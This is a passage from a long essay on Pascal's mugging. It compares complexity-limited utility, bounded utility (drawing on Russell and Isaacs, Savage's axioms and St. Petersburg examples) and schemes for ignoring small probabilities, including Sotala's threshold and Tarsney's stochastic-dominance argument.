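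Wei Dai then described a simulated world containing 3^^^^3 copies of a utopian planet and 3^^^^3 copies of a planet that is pleasant but less good. Pressing a button turns X of the utopias into the lesser kind, where X is a random number of 10^100 digits. Describing the world then requires describing X, which takes more than 10^100 bits, whereas describing 3^^^^3 takes very few. The button therefore makes the world much more complex, even though every change it makes is for the worse. If utility equalled complexity, the agent should give up almost anything to press it.

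The reply was that complexity limits utility but does not set it. More downgrades are always worse, so X of them are bad, but less bad than 3^^^3 if X is smaller, and never as bad as downgrading all the utopias. The agent should therefore pay to stop the button from being pressed, which is sensible. But this reply also removes most of the difference between the proposal and a plain ceiling. If more happy lives are always better, no smaller number of lives can be worth more than 3^^^^3 lives. Suppose the outcome with 3^^^^3 lives takes 100 bits to describe. Then every number of lives up to 3^^^^3 is worth at most 100 times α, and an extra arrow adds only a few bits. Tadaki's theorem no longer applies, because the utility of most numbers is far below its limit, but the agent now behaves as if it had a ceiling over any range of numbers that a person could name.

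The thread also contains a much looser proposal. When jsteinhardt asked whether the idea was that utility must stay below some constant divided by the prior probability, komponisto said yes. A scenario with a prior of 10^(−1000) has a complexity of about 3,322 bits, so the original limit caps its utility at 3,322 times α, while the looser limit allows 10^1000 units. The looser limit is the decay requirement applied to utilities instead of beliefs, and it allows infinitely many outcomes to each contribute a full unit to expected utility.

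### A fixed ceiling

Bounded utility sets a limit that does not depend on the outcome. If nothing can be worth more than B, and the agent assigns probability q to the mugger delivering, no promise is worth more than qB. Pascal can therefore safely settle on q before he hears the size of the promised payoff, as Bostrom's mugger asks him to.

Suppose Pascal values x happy days at Bx/(B + x) utils, where B is one million. One day is still worth about 1 util, and a thousand days are worth about 999, so his everyday choices hardly change. Beyond a million days, extra days add less and less.

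| Days promised | Utility | Expected utility if q is 10^(−16) | Expected utility if q is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 10^(−13) | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 5 × 10^(−11) | 5 |
| 1 billion | 999,001 | 10^(−10) | 9.99 |
| 10^18 | just under 1 million | 10^(−10) | 10 |

Pascal's wallet is worth 1 util, so at the probability he gave in Bostrom's story, 10^(−16), he keeps it whatever the mugger promises. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, he hands it over for a promise of a million days. The mugger has to raise Pascal's probability above about one in a million, which from 10^(−16) would take ten independent demonstrations, each ten times as probable from a real magician as from a fraud. With a ceiling on utility, Pascal may believe whatever the evidence supports, and about ten demonstrations are enough for any very large promise, whereas under the family requirement the number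 needed grows with the promise.

### The ticket that beats all of its prizes

One argument for an upper bound on utility doesn't depend on mugging cases. Without such an argument, the bound would be an ad hoc way to stop an agent from paying the mugger. The argument starts from the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss lands heads, and it doubles with each further toss needed.

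Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every extra dollar equally. A version of the game that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if all n land tails, is worth exactly $n to her. The full game always pays at least as much and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than $n to her, for every n. But every prize it could pay is finite, so Lin prefers playing the full game to receiving any of its possible prizes.

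Lin owns such a ticket, A. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 plus ticket B, which has the same odds but depends on a different coin, in exchange for A. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes B worth $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including $116, so she refuses the trade and goes home. She would have done the same whatever B's result, so the trip was certain to leave her with A and $50 less than if she had stayed home.

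Lin still loses money if she plans ahead. In another version, the stranger will visit her, tell her how A turned out and offer B in exchange for A and $100. Lin can foresee that she will accept, since any result for A will be finite. She would rather lose $50 now than end up with B and $100 less, so she pays the stranger $50 to stay away. She has paid to avoid free and accurate information, even though she could have listened to it and kept A.

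Lin breaks a rule that Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or countably infinite list of cases, each with a positive probability. If B is at least as good as A in every case, B must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better in some case, it must be better overall. Lin prefers B given each possible result of A, and prefers A given each possible result of B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

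An agent whose utility has a ceiling avoids this. If Lin valued money by the formula in the last example, the ticket would be worth only about $19 to her, so any prize of $32 or more would be better. After learning that B pays $16, she would take the $16 and the extra $100 and be glad she had made the trip.

The case for the principle rests on its similarity to the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, which is the same requirement restricted to finitely many cases and is central to expected utility theory. Defenders of Savage's principle argue that people who violate it choose strategies that are certain to turn out worse than others available to them, pay to avoid information, and ignore the advice of better informed friends who share their values. Lin does all of this. A friend who had seen B's result would tell her not to trade, and she would know this beforehand. If such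 behaviour counts against her when there are five possible results, it is hard to see why it should not when there are infinitely many.

Some philosophers think that a person's choices at different times are like the choices of different people, so a series of choices can be bad overall even if no single choice is irrational. Russell and Isaacs reply that this weakens the argument for Savage's principle just as much. Lin could also decide on a strategy at the start and stick to it. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* considers this a possible way to keep unbounded utility, since agents have other reasons to bind themselves to rules, but calls such commitments messy, risky and ad hoc compared with a bounded utility function. Russell and Isaacs object more strongly that an agent who must ignore its preferences after making one large decision no longer uses decision theory to guide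 its choices.

### Savage's seventh axiom

In 1954, Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from seven conditions on preferences, usually called P1 to P7. The first six yield a utility function that correctly ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes, and P7 extends the ranking to gambles with infinitely many. Put simply, under P7 one gamble is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other could produce.

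Two St. Petersburg tickets again cause a contradiction. Tickets A and B have the same odds, so they must be equally good. Ticket A is better than any prize B could pay, even with a dollar added to each of B's prizes. By P7, A is therefore at least as good as B with the extra dollar. But B with the extra dollar is better than B, which is as good as A, so A would be better than itself.

Peter Fishburn later proved that Savage's axioms imply a bounded utility function, and Savage acknowledged the result in a footnote to a later edition. This history is evidence that the ceiling on utility is not ad hoc. Savage wanted P7 so that his theory would handle infinite gambles, including harmless ones with bounded payoffs. He did not set out to limit utility, and the mugging problem was posed half a century later. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition, which also had nothing to do with muggers, led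 to a ceiling too.

One can also treat the ceiling on utility as proof that an axiom is wrong. *Utility need not be bounded* does this by modifying Savage's system. Everything that satisfies his axioms still satisfies the new ones, but so do some agents with unbounded utility. The St. Petersburg game becomes a second-class act, like a function whose integral is infinite, and the new system entirely excludes a version in which every other payoff is a loss. According to the paper, the new system removes all force from the argument that utility must have a ceiling because Savage's axioms imply one.

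It removes the force of an appeal to Savage's authority, but it is less effective against Lin's story, which depends on what she would do with two tickets and not on P7. If both tickets count as infinitely valuable, so does either ticket with $100 taken away, and the theory no longer implies that she should mind losing the $100.

### What the derivation leaves open

Russell and Isaacs derive a condition called Limitedness, which forbids any infinite series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, compared with some fixed starting point. Bostrom's Pascal violates this condition because he counts 2, 4, 8 and 16 happy days as each twice as good as the last. Russell and Isaacs do not conclude that utility must have an ordinary numerical ceiling, because Limitedness allows one thing to be infinitely better than another. In their example, Maggie thinks that visiting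 the aquarium is infinitely better than visiting the park, so she ranks gambles by the chance of the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break ties.

Maggie would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-googol chance of the aquarium, so a mugger who offers aquarium tickets can take the park from her every time. Limitedness blocks muggers who promise more of the same good, but not those who promise something infinitely better. Blocking those also requires the Archimedean axiom, which says that no prospect is infinitely better than another. The derivation needs that axiom to show that preferences satisfying the principle have an ordinary bounded utility function. The axiom is a standard part of expected utility theory, but Russell and Isaacs reject it and think that its main attraction is to make the mathematics easier.

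The derivation also relies on gambles with infinitely many outcomes, while the mugger offers only one finite reward. Suppose both of Lin's tickets stop after 1,000 tosses, so that each is worth $1,000 on average. After travelling to Long Beach, she will trade only if B has won at least $1,024, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening. She will usually go home $50 poorer, but the rare large prizes make the trip worth about $1,939 to her on average, compared with $1,000 for staying at home. She has no reason to avoid the information, and no strategy is sure to do better than hers. An agent that meets only finite gambles can have unbounded utility, pay every mugger and never violate the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

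A defender of a ceiling on utility has two replies. First, an agent with a simplicity prior faces infinite gambles even if nobody offers it one, because, by de Blanc's theorem, its expected utilities do not converge. Second, questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. Russell and Isaacs point out that nobody has a finite list of everything they might see when they look out of the window.

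The agent could escape by changing its beliefs instead. If it satisfies the all-events version of the Anti-Mugging Axiom, its expected utility is finite and it gives no probability to holding a ticket like Lin's. Her story then supports accepting either a ceiling on utility or that axiom. Russell and Isaacs would not accept this as a full escape, because they care about which choices an agent endorses, even in situations it will never face. A theory that ranks every possible gamble has to rank Lin's tickets. One could reply that a flaw in preferences about a situation of probability zero is minor, but the theory would still give no coherent guidance to someone who did hold the tickets.

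### Where the ceiling lies

None of these arguments determines how high the ceiling should be. A utility function capped at 3^^^^3 happy days satisfies every axiom that one capped at a million does.

The ceiling can be defined in terms of choices. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth B, the wallet is worth 1, and Pascal would give up the wallet for a chance of the best outcome if that chance is above p, but not if it is below p. Then B is 1/p. If p is one in a million, the ceiling is a million happy days' worth of utility, and if p is 10^(−100), it is 10^100. The figure depends on how Pascal feels about risk, so a theorist doesn't need to choose it for him.

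In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, jsteinhardt used this connection to argue that people's utility must be bounded. If nothing is so bad that you would pay $5 to remove a 10^(−100) chance of it, then you regard no outcome as more than 10^100 times as bad as losing $5. The same reasoning about good outcomes gives an upper bound. The algebra is right, but komponisto asked why anyone should grant the premise, and said that he didn't know what his values would look like on a galactic scale. The reply was that events with a probability of 10^(−100) don't happen. That is a reason to ignore small probabilities rather than to bound utility, and it would apply equally to someone whose utility is unbounded.

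The circularity is hard to avoid. The axioms give Pascal an independent reason to accept some ceiling on utility, but he can locate his own ceiling only by asking which long shots he would take, and a mugging is a long shot. If he reasons that his ceiling must be below 10^16 because he would never give the mugger his wallet, he is using his refusal to set the ceiling that is supposed to justify that refusal.

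### Mugging an agent that has a ceiling

A mugger can exploit a high ceiling without threatening 3^^^^3 lives. Scott Alexander, writing in the same thread, proposed one who threatens to destroy the universe unless given $1. If the universe has 50 quadrillion intelligent inhabitants at a time and will last for another billion generations, the mugger is threatening 5 × 10^25 beings. At $100,000 per life, the loss would be $5 × 10^30, and an agent should pay unless it gives the threat a probability below 2 × 10^(−31).

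Suppose the agent's probability is 10^(−20), and that it wants a ceiling low enough to let it refuse. No loss can then be worse than losing $10^20, or the deaths of 10^15 people, which is only a fiftieth of the people alive in that universe at one time. The agent would have to regard the end of everything as no worse than losing that fiftieth would be if every life counted in full. A ceiling low enough to stop this mugger therefore makes the agent treat enormous real disasters as barely worse than smaller ones, and raising it enough to avoid this would leave the agent open to him.

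Komponisto answered that solving the mugging was never supposed to show that people needn't worry about threats to the world's existence. This seems fair, since his aim was to explain why a figure like 3^^^^3 should not frighten anyone, and a threat to a universe of known size is closer to ordinary risk. But he thereby concedes that a ceiling on utility stops only some muggers. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that even theories that rule out chasing ever larger payoffs at ever smaller probabilities tend to recommend some long-shot bets, with counterintuitive results.

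A mugger can also exploit an agent's doubt about its own values. Suppose an agent is 99.9 percent sure that the value of lives levels off at a billion, but gives a 0.1 percent chance to the view that every life counts equally without limit. If it averages the two views, a promise of N lives is worth at least N/1,000. If a mugger promises 10^30 lives and the agent believes the promise with probability 10^(−16), the offer has an expected value of at least 10^11 lives. Averaging therefore leaves the agent's utility without a limit. The agent can restore one by scaling the two views so that the best outcome counts equally on both, but it must first replace the unlimited view with a limited one, because the unlimited view has no finite best outcome to scale.

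### Life near the ceiling

The most persistent objection to a ceiling on utility concerns agents that already have a great deal. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who argued that if there is a ceiling, then we should give up a thousand years of complete happiness, starting at some future date, for a Snickers bar today. They also quote a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in which Methuselah prefers any chance above zero of extra years of life to a guaranteed dollar, provided the number of years is large enough for that chance. His preferences seem perfectly sensible, but they are incompatible with a ceiling on utility.

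McGee's example assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same utility whatever the future holds. If a long and happy future already puts someone near the ceiling, the bar adds almost nothing. A bounded utility function can also leave the ranking of guaranteed outcomes unchanged. jsteinhardt notes that even a machine whose only goal is paperclips can have one, provided that more paperclips always score higher. The ceiling affects how the agent compares gambles, which is what "utility" measures in decision theory, not how much the agent cares about each paperclip.

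The effect on gambles is still large. With a ceiling of one million and the earlier formula applied to lives instead of days, a world with 10^12 happy lives has a utility of about 999,999, and a world with 10^15 has just under 1 million. The extra 999 trillion lives add less utility than the first life. To gain them, the agent would accept at most a one-in-a-million risk of losing everybody.

If utility is bounded below as well as above, the agent behaves in the opposite way when facing great harms. Suppose x deaths have a utility of −Bx/(B + x), so that a million deaths score −500,000 and four million score −800,000. The agent then prefers an even chance of four million deaths, which has an expected utility of −400,000, to a certain million, even though the gamble kills twice as many people on average.

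Beckstead and Thomas observe that on such views, events in remote regions of space and time, which the agent can't affect, can also determine which act is best. Suppose the agent can save a million lives for certain or take an even chance of saving three million. If no other lives count towards its total, the options are worth 500,000 and 375,000, and it should take the certain million. If archaeologists discover that nine million people lived happily in some forgotten civilization, the options add about 9,100 and 11,500, and it should gamble. An exponential curve, B × (1 − e^(−x/B)), would remove this dependence, but it has no lower bound.

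Unlimited concern for people raises similar problems. Zachary Goodsell, whose dissertation *Unbounded Utility* (2023) covers the subject, proved in 2021 that three attractive principles conflict. The first is stochastic dominance. The second is impartiality, which says it doesn't matter who has which life. The third says that two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in each, and the same chances of a good life if they do exist.

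A St. Petersburg game with people as prizes shows how these principles clash. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. Two happy people will exist if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight if it happens on the third, and so on. Each result has its own group of people, so the two people in the first group each have a 1/2 chance of existing, the four in the second each have a 1/4 chance, and so on. In a new arrangement, the first two groups share the first result, the next two share the second, and so on. Each result is divided into equally likely parts, and different members of a group exist in different parts, so that everyone has the same chance of existing as before. But every result now has twice as many people, with four instead of two on the first and eight instead of four on the second. The last principle implies that the new arrangement is no better,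 while stochastic dominance and impartiality imply that it is better.

An agent with a ceiling on the total value of lives obeys the first two principles, so it must reject the last. It cares which people would exist together, even when no individual's prospects change. For example, it considers a 50% chance of two million happy people, and otherwise none, worse than a guaranteed one million, even though each of the two million possible people may have a 50% chance of existing under both options.

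Russell and Isaacs find examples about saving large numbers of people more troubling than examples about one person's own future, because in the former rationality seems to conflict with morality and not just with prudence. They think the arguments for the Countable Sure Thing Principle are among the best in decision theory, but they also find Methuselah's preferences reasonable and are not sure what to think. Their distrust of intuition also applies to the mugging. In one experiment they cite, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as others did to save 20,000, so a feeling that 10^18 happy days can't be worth a wallet may partly reflect an inability to feel the difference between large numbers.

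## Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent with a ceiling on utility must at some point stop caring much about additional lives. If it instead ignored very unlikely outcomes, it could keep valuing every life equally. Small-probability discounting treats every probability below some threshold, t, as zero when the agent makes decisions, without changing the agent's beliefs. If t is one in a trillion, Bostrom's Pascal can still think the mugger has a 10^(−16) chance of delivering, but he ignores that chance when deciding and keeps his wallet whatever the mugger promises.

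Outcome discounting applies the threshold to single outcomes. For each option, the agent deletes every outcome with a probability below t, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and calculates expected utility as usual. Tail discounting applies the threshold to the extremes of a gamble. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, then deletes an outcome if the chance of doing at least that well, or the chance of doing at least that badly, is below t.

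Both versions give the St. Petersburg game a modest value. If t is one in a million, outcome discounting keeps only the first 19 prizes, because the twentieth has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. The game is therefore worth about 19 utils. Tail discounting also keeps the twentieth prize, because the chance of winning at least that much is 1 in 524,288, so the game is worth about 20 utils.

### Reasons for having a threshold

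In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith proposed in the journal *Mind* that for every gamble in a decision problem, there is some probability above zero such that a rational agent need not consider outcomes less likely than that. He argues, without appealing to mugging cases, that choosing is a practical activity and that no practical activity requires infinite precision. An engineer who orders a steel rod, for example, specifies its length to within some tolerance.

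This is a good reason to ignore details that would hardly change the answer. But when Pascal ignores a 10^(−16) chance of 10^18 happy days, the expected gain from paying drops from 100 days to nothing, and his decision reverses. Smith's threshold can also differ from one gamble to the next, so his principle allows a threshold of 10^(−17) for the mugger's offer, in which case Pascal would still pay.

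Bradley Monton's 2019 defense of discounting relied more directly on the unwanted results of maximizing expected utility. He argued that people who maximize it would end up needlessly poor in the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero regardless of the payoff. But this argument supports a ceiling on utility equally well.

In the LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), Kaj Sotala tried to derive the threshold from the long-run defence of expected value, which assumes that the agent will make enough similar bets for its average winnings to settle near the expected value. Suppose a deal offers a 10^(−21) chance of 10^100 happy lives. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals and would still have a 99.9999999998 percent chance of never seeing one pay off. Sotala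 therefore suggested ignoring a probability if the agent can expect less than one payoff from a lifetime of such deals.

His example gives an agent 1,000 units of time and three kinds of deal. One kind offers a utility based on Graham's number, which is far larger than 3^^^^3.

| Deal | Time needed | Chance of paying off | Expected utility of one deal | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime total under the rule |
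|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 10^14 | 10^(Graham's number) | about 3 × 10^(−12) | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent should spend its life on deal C. However, Sotala admitted that requiring one expected payoff is probably too strict, since it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts. He replaced it with a parameter, R, for the smallest expected number of payoffs that an agent takes seriously, and said he was stuck on how to set it.

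A commenter described a lottery that would profit from people who set their threshold too high. Ten thousand people take tickets, and each receives $1 except for one, chosen at random, who must pay $20,000. Each ticket loses about $1 on average, but anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will take one.

Another commenter thought that the threshold need not be arbitrary, because one could choose the threshold that gives the best median outcome over a lifetime. With L independent chances at an event of probability p, the event will probably happen at least once if p exceeds about 0.69/L. The commenter's rule therefore amounts to setting R at about 0.69, so someone with a one in ten lifetime chance of a serious car crash would still not wear a seat belt.

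Sotala's argument is more independent of the mugging than Monton's, since the long-run defence of expected value is much older than the mugging. But the argument shows at most that this defence fails for rare events, and lacking a reason to maximize expected value doesn't give an agent a reason to count a probability as zero. Tarsney points out that most decision theorists already think the long-run defence fails, because nobody makes infinitely many independent choices. They rely instead on axioms about preferences, such as Savage's, which also apply to single choices.

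The proposal also makes rational choice depend on what counts as a lifetime. A critic asked whether a person frozen for 1,000 years should count those years. Sotala answered that lifespan already affects which deals are sensible. Someone on their deathbed might reasonably accept a 99 percent chance of immediate death for a 1 percent chance of 20 more healthy years, while a young person would not. But expected utility theory implies both conclusions with a single rule, because the young person has more to lose.

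One forum critic called rounding small probabilities to zero "a patch, not a solution". This criticism fits Sotala's version fairly well, since he explained in the comments that he had first said he just ignored such probabilities, and looked for a principle after somebody called this ad hoc. Smith's reason isn't open to this criticism, but it doesn't support a threshold high enough to protect Pascal from the mugger.

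### An event in a trillion pieces

Outcome discounting depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding and destroying a town, and the threshold t is one in a trillion. If the agent treats the explosion as one outcome, it takes the risk into account. If it distinguishes a trillion equally likely moments at which the plant might explode, each of these explosions has a probability of 10^(−15), so the agent ignores them all and treats the plant as safe. If it also divided up the possibility of no explosion this way, it would ignore every outcome and have nothing left to calculate with.

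A commenter on Sotala's post gave an example from ordinary life. If an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases, someone who considers the risks one at a time will ignore them all. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63 percent.

Tail discounting solves this version of the problem. However finely the agent divides the explosion into separate outcomes, the chance of an outcome at least as bad as a destroyed town is still about 1 in 1,000, so the agent doesn't ignore the explosions.

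But an agent can still split a large risk across many choices. Suppose the threshold t is one in a million, and each press of a button gives the agent a grain of rice and a 1 in 2 million chance of death. Under tail discounting, the agent ignores the risk and presses every time. Its chance of surviving 10 million presses is less than 1 percent, and if it does survive, it will have a few sacks of rice.

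In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs made a related objection to Smith, arguing that ignoring small probabilities must either violate dominance reasoning or permit arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. In reply, Smith questioned whether the infinite decisions in the argument were legitimate and denied that its conclusion was so bad.

The natural reply to the button case is to apply the threshold to the whole plan of pressing 10 million times. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of somebody, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information. If officials approve a trillion products, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing someone, they should expect one death. To count that death, each official has to know about all the approvals,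 including those other officials will make in the future.

Even for a single choice, tail discounting ignores information that seems relevant. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises several objections to excluding improbable states of the world, and two of them also apply to tail discounting. An agent who discounts tails is indifferent between a small enough risk and a much smaller one, and between a small enough risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a much worse one. If t is one in a trillion, the agent would not care whether a machine had a 10^(−13) or a 10^(−20) chance of killing everyone, or whether an accident with a 10^(−13) chance would kill ten people or ten billion.

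A discounter could use the ignored outcomes to break ties. It would then choose the safer machine if both cost the same, but would still choose the more dangerous one to save a penny.

### Just above and just below the threshold

A sharp threshold can also make an agent care far too much about a minute change in probability. Suppose the threshold t is one in a trillion, and an agent's chance of winning 10^40 happy days is 10^(−30) below t. The agent treats this chance as zero. If the chance rises to t, the agent values it at 10^28 expected days. The agent would therefore give up nearly 10^28 guaranteed days for an improvement that ordinary expected utility theory values at only 10^10 days.

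Conversely, an agent with exactly a one-in-a-trillion chance of the prize would refuse to lower that chance by 10^(−30), even to make the prize 10^100 times as large. Discounting can thus lead to both recklessness and timidity, the two faults Beckstead and Thomas describe. They include a refined version of discounting among the theories they examine.

Several people discussing Sotala's post tried to smooth out the threshold. One suggested counting risks in full if they are likely to happen once in a lifetime, ignoring them if they are less than a hundredth as likely, and interpolating in between. He then noticed that for an enormous harm this only moves the jump, perhaps from events that happen every 80 years to events that happen every 8,000.

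Another way to avoid the jump is to ignore small differences in probability between the options being compared, but this leads to circular preferences. Suppose the threshold t is one in a million, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 billion happy days, which is worth 10 million expected days. A trader offers one guaranteed day for each reduction of 1 in 2 million in this chance. Each reduction is below the threshold, so the agent accepts every trade. After 2,000 trades, it has 2,000 guaranteed days and no chance of the prize. The difference in probability between this and its original position is 1 in 1,000, which is above the threshold, so the agent will give up all 2,000 days and one more to get its original chance back.

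This is a money pump in the full sense, unlike the mugging itself. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the ones it was meant to avoid or to cyclic preferences. Cibinel also argues that letting the threshold vary with the context leads to one of the same two problems.

### A money pump without a cycle

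An agent can avoid cycles by evaluating each option separately and accepting the jump at the threshold. A trader can still exploit the agent, because discounting violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you also prefer a ticket with some chance of the first to a ticket with the same chance of the second, when the tickets are otherwise identical.

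Let t be one in a million again. A long shot offers a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 billion happy days, and a safe option offers 1,000 days for certain. The long shot's chance is above the threshold, so the agent values it at 100,000 days and prefers it to the safe option.

Now suppose the agent receives its chosen option only if it first wins a draw with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Before the draw, the probability of winning the long shot's prize is 1 in 100 million, which the agent treats as zero. The safe option gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 days. That chance is worth one day, so the agent now prefers the safe option.

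If the agent starts with the long shot, a trader can get it to give up an hour of happiness in exchange for the safe option before the draw. If the agent loses the draw, it has given up the hour for nothing. If it wins, the long shot becomes attractive again, and the agent gives up another hour to switch back. Either way, the agent is worse off than if it had never traded.

One reply is that the agent should look ahead, so that it can refuse the first trade if it knows it will switch back after winning. But suppose it already has the safe option and expects the trader to return after the draw. By its present standards, switching back would throw away something worth a day of happiness, so it would give up several hours of happiness to keep the trader away, although it could keep the safe option without giving up anything by turning him down. Russell and Isaacs's Lin made the same kind of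 sacrifice to avoid information. The agent could instead commit to a plan, as Lin could, and ignore what it prefers after the draw.

Sotala was not very worried about such problems, since human preferences are probably incoherent too. He suspected that it would be better to detect exploitative sets of trades as they happen and adjust the preferences involved. This would stop a trader from exploiting the agent in the same way again, but the agent's view of the long shot would still depend on whether an irrelevant draw has taken place yet. An agent with a ceiling on utility satisfies the independence axiom and does not have this problem.

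### Deriving the permission from dominance

Tarsney reaches a similar result without deleting any probabilities. He starts from stochastic dominance, which compares two options by their chances of reaching each level of value. In one of his examples, the Heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though the Heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least $1, but only the Tails ticket gives any chance of $2.

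Hardly anybody disputes that choosing a dominated option is irrational, since the dominating option is at least as likely to reach any given level of value. Tarsney makes the much more controversial claim that rationality requires only that we avoid dominated options.

By itself this seems far too permissive. It would allow someone who only wants to save lives to choose a 51 percent chance of saving 10 people over a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000, because the first option gives a better chance of saving anybody. Tarsney's solution is to include the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world. If an agent cares about the total value in existence, an option's result is what it contributes plus a background amount that the agent can't affect. Uncertainty about that background amount can make one option dominate another.

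Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any level of total value x, a successful gamble brings the total up to x or more if the background is up to two lives below x. A failed gamble brings the total below x if the background is at least x but less than one life above it. Since success and failure are equally likely, gambling improves the chance of reaching x whenever the background is more likely to be in the first range than in the second. If this is true for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

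It is true whenever the background's probability density, roughly the probability per life, never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. Tarsney's theorem generalizes this to say that a gamble dominates doing nothing if the ratio of its expected gains to its expected losses exceeds the largest factor by which the density changes over the distance between its best and worst results. Here the expected gain is 1 life and the expected loss is half a life, so the ratio is two, and the distance is three lives.

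This works for ordinary gambles if the background is spread widely enough and has exponential or heavier tails. Such tails limit how much the density can change from one unit of value to the next, however far out one goes. Another of Tarsney's theorems covers the mugging. If a gamble is worse than the alternative at some levels of value when the background is left out, there is a probability threshold below which its good outcomes cannot make it dominant, however good they are.

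Tarsney considers an agent with very modest uncertainty, who is 95 percent sure that the background lies within 500 lives of a central figure. The agent can do nothing or accept a 50 percent chance of causing one death in exchange for some chance of a benefit. He compares a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are much heavier.

| Possible benefit | Chance needed for a higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance (Laplace) | Chance needed for dominance (Cauchy) |
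|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 25% | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 lives | 0.025% | 0.30% | 0.95% |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance is almost as demanding as expected value. For the larger benefit, the agent may refuse until the chance of getting it is about 12 times what expected value requires under the Laplace distribution, and about 38 times under the Cauchy. The Laplace threshold is a 0.30 percent chance, and raising the benefit further hardly changes it, even if the gamble might save 3^^^3 lives.

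Unlike outcome discounting, this threshold applies to all the good outcomes together, so dividing them up makes no difference. It also follows from the agent's uncertainty and the options available, so it has an independent justification that Sotala's R lacks.

### How uncertain the agent has to be

Tarsney also compares saving one life for certain with a small chance of enabling 10^52 future lives, a figure he takes from Bostrom. The lowest chance at which the agent must take the long shot is roughly 1 divided by the width of the agent's uncertainty, measured as the range that contains the middle half of the background distribution. The table applies this threshold to two long shots.

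| Width of the uncertainty, in lives | Chance above which the agent must take the long shot | A long shot of 1 in 10^16 | A long shot of 1 in 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | may refuse | may refuse |
| 10^9 | about 1 in 10^9 | may refuse | may refuse |
| 10^20 | about 1 in 10^20 | must accept | may refuse |
| 10^40 | about 1 in 10^40 | must accept | must accept |

Tarsney considers 10^9 a conservative minimum for anyone uncertain about the total value in the universe. The observable part alone contains at least 200 billion galaxies, and cosmologists know of no upper limit to the size of the whole. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a 10^(−16) chance of keeping his promise. If Pascal cares about everybody's happy days as much as his own, he must pay for a large enough promise once his uncertainty about the total is wider than about 10^16 happy days, or only about 300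 billion human lifetimes. A selfish Pascal, whose uncertainty covers only his own future, may keep his wallet.

Tarsney accepts that the theory may require some gambles that seem Pascalian. He thinks the arguments for rejecting dominated options are much stronger than intuitions about long shots, so such a case would teach us something about what we ought to do. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* also stresses that, under extreme uncertainty, the gamble can stochastically dominate the supposed guarantee. The position is consistent, but it does not protect against muggers in general. An agent can safely refuse Yudkowsky's mugger, whose claim has a probability of perhaps 1 in 10^301,030, only if the agent's uncertainty is narrower than about 10^301,030 lives.

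The shape of the distribution can matter as much as its width. Suppose the background follows a bell curve, whose tails are thinner than exponential, with the same 95 percent range of 500 lives either way. The even gamble on saving two lives or causing one death then no longer dominates doing nothing. It slightly raises the chance of ending up more than about 30,000 lives below the average, because the density there more than doubles over a short distance. The chance that the background is that low is around 1 in 10^3,000. An agent may therefore refuse an excellent gamble because of possibilities far less likely than the ones Pascal wants to ignore.

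Tarsney has a good reply, which is that nobody should be certain of a bell curve. If an agent gives any credence to a distribution with heavier tails, that distribution determines the tails of the mixture. In this example, even if the agent gave the Laplace distribution only a one-in-a-million credence, it would dominate the mixture beyond about seven standard deviations from the average, long before the bell curve causes trouble. He adds that an agent whose distribution had thinner tails would have to be extremely confident about which of two nearly identical totals was correct, with no evidence to tell them apart.

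He also supports heavy tails with a prior that cosmologists have used for the curvature of space. On this prior, the probability density for a finite universe of volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3), so it falls much more slowly than an exponential. Observations can't correct the tail, because they can't distinguish a very large universe from a slightly larger one. If the universe is infinite, the argument needs a theory of how to compare infinite worlds, and ethicists haven't agreed on one.

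Tarsney's theorems also may not apply to the mugging without modification, because they require the background to be independent of what the chosen option yields. If the mugger really can create 3^^^3 happy people, our world is probably part of something much larger, which may already contain enormous amounts of happiness or misery. The background would then depend on whether he is telling the truth.

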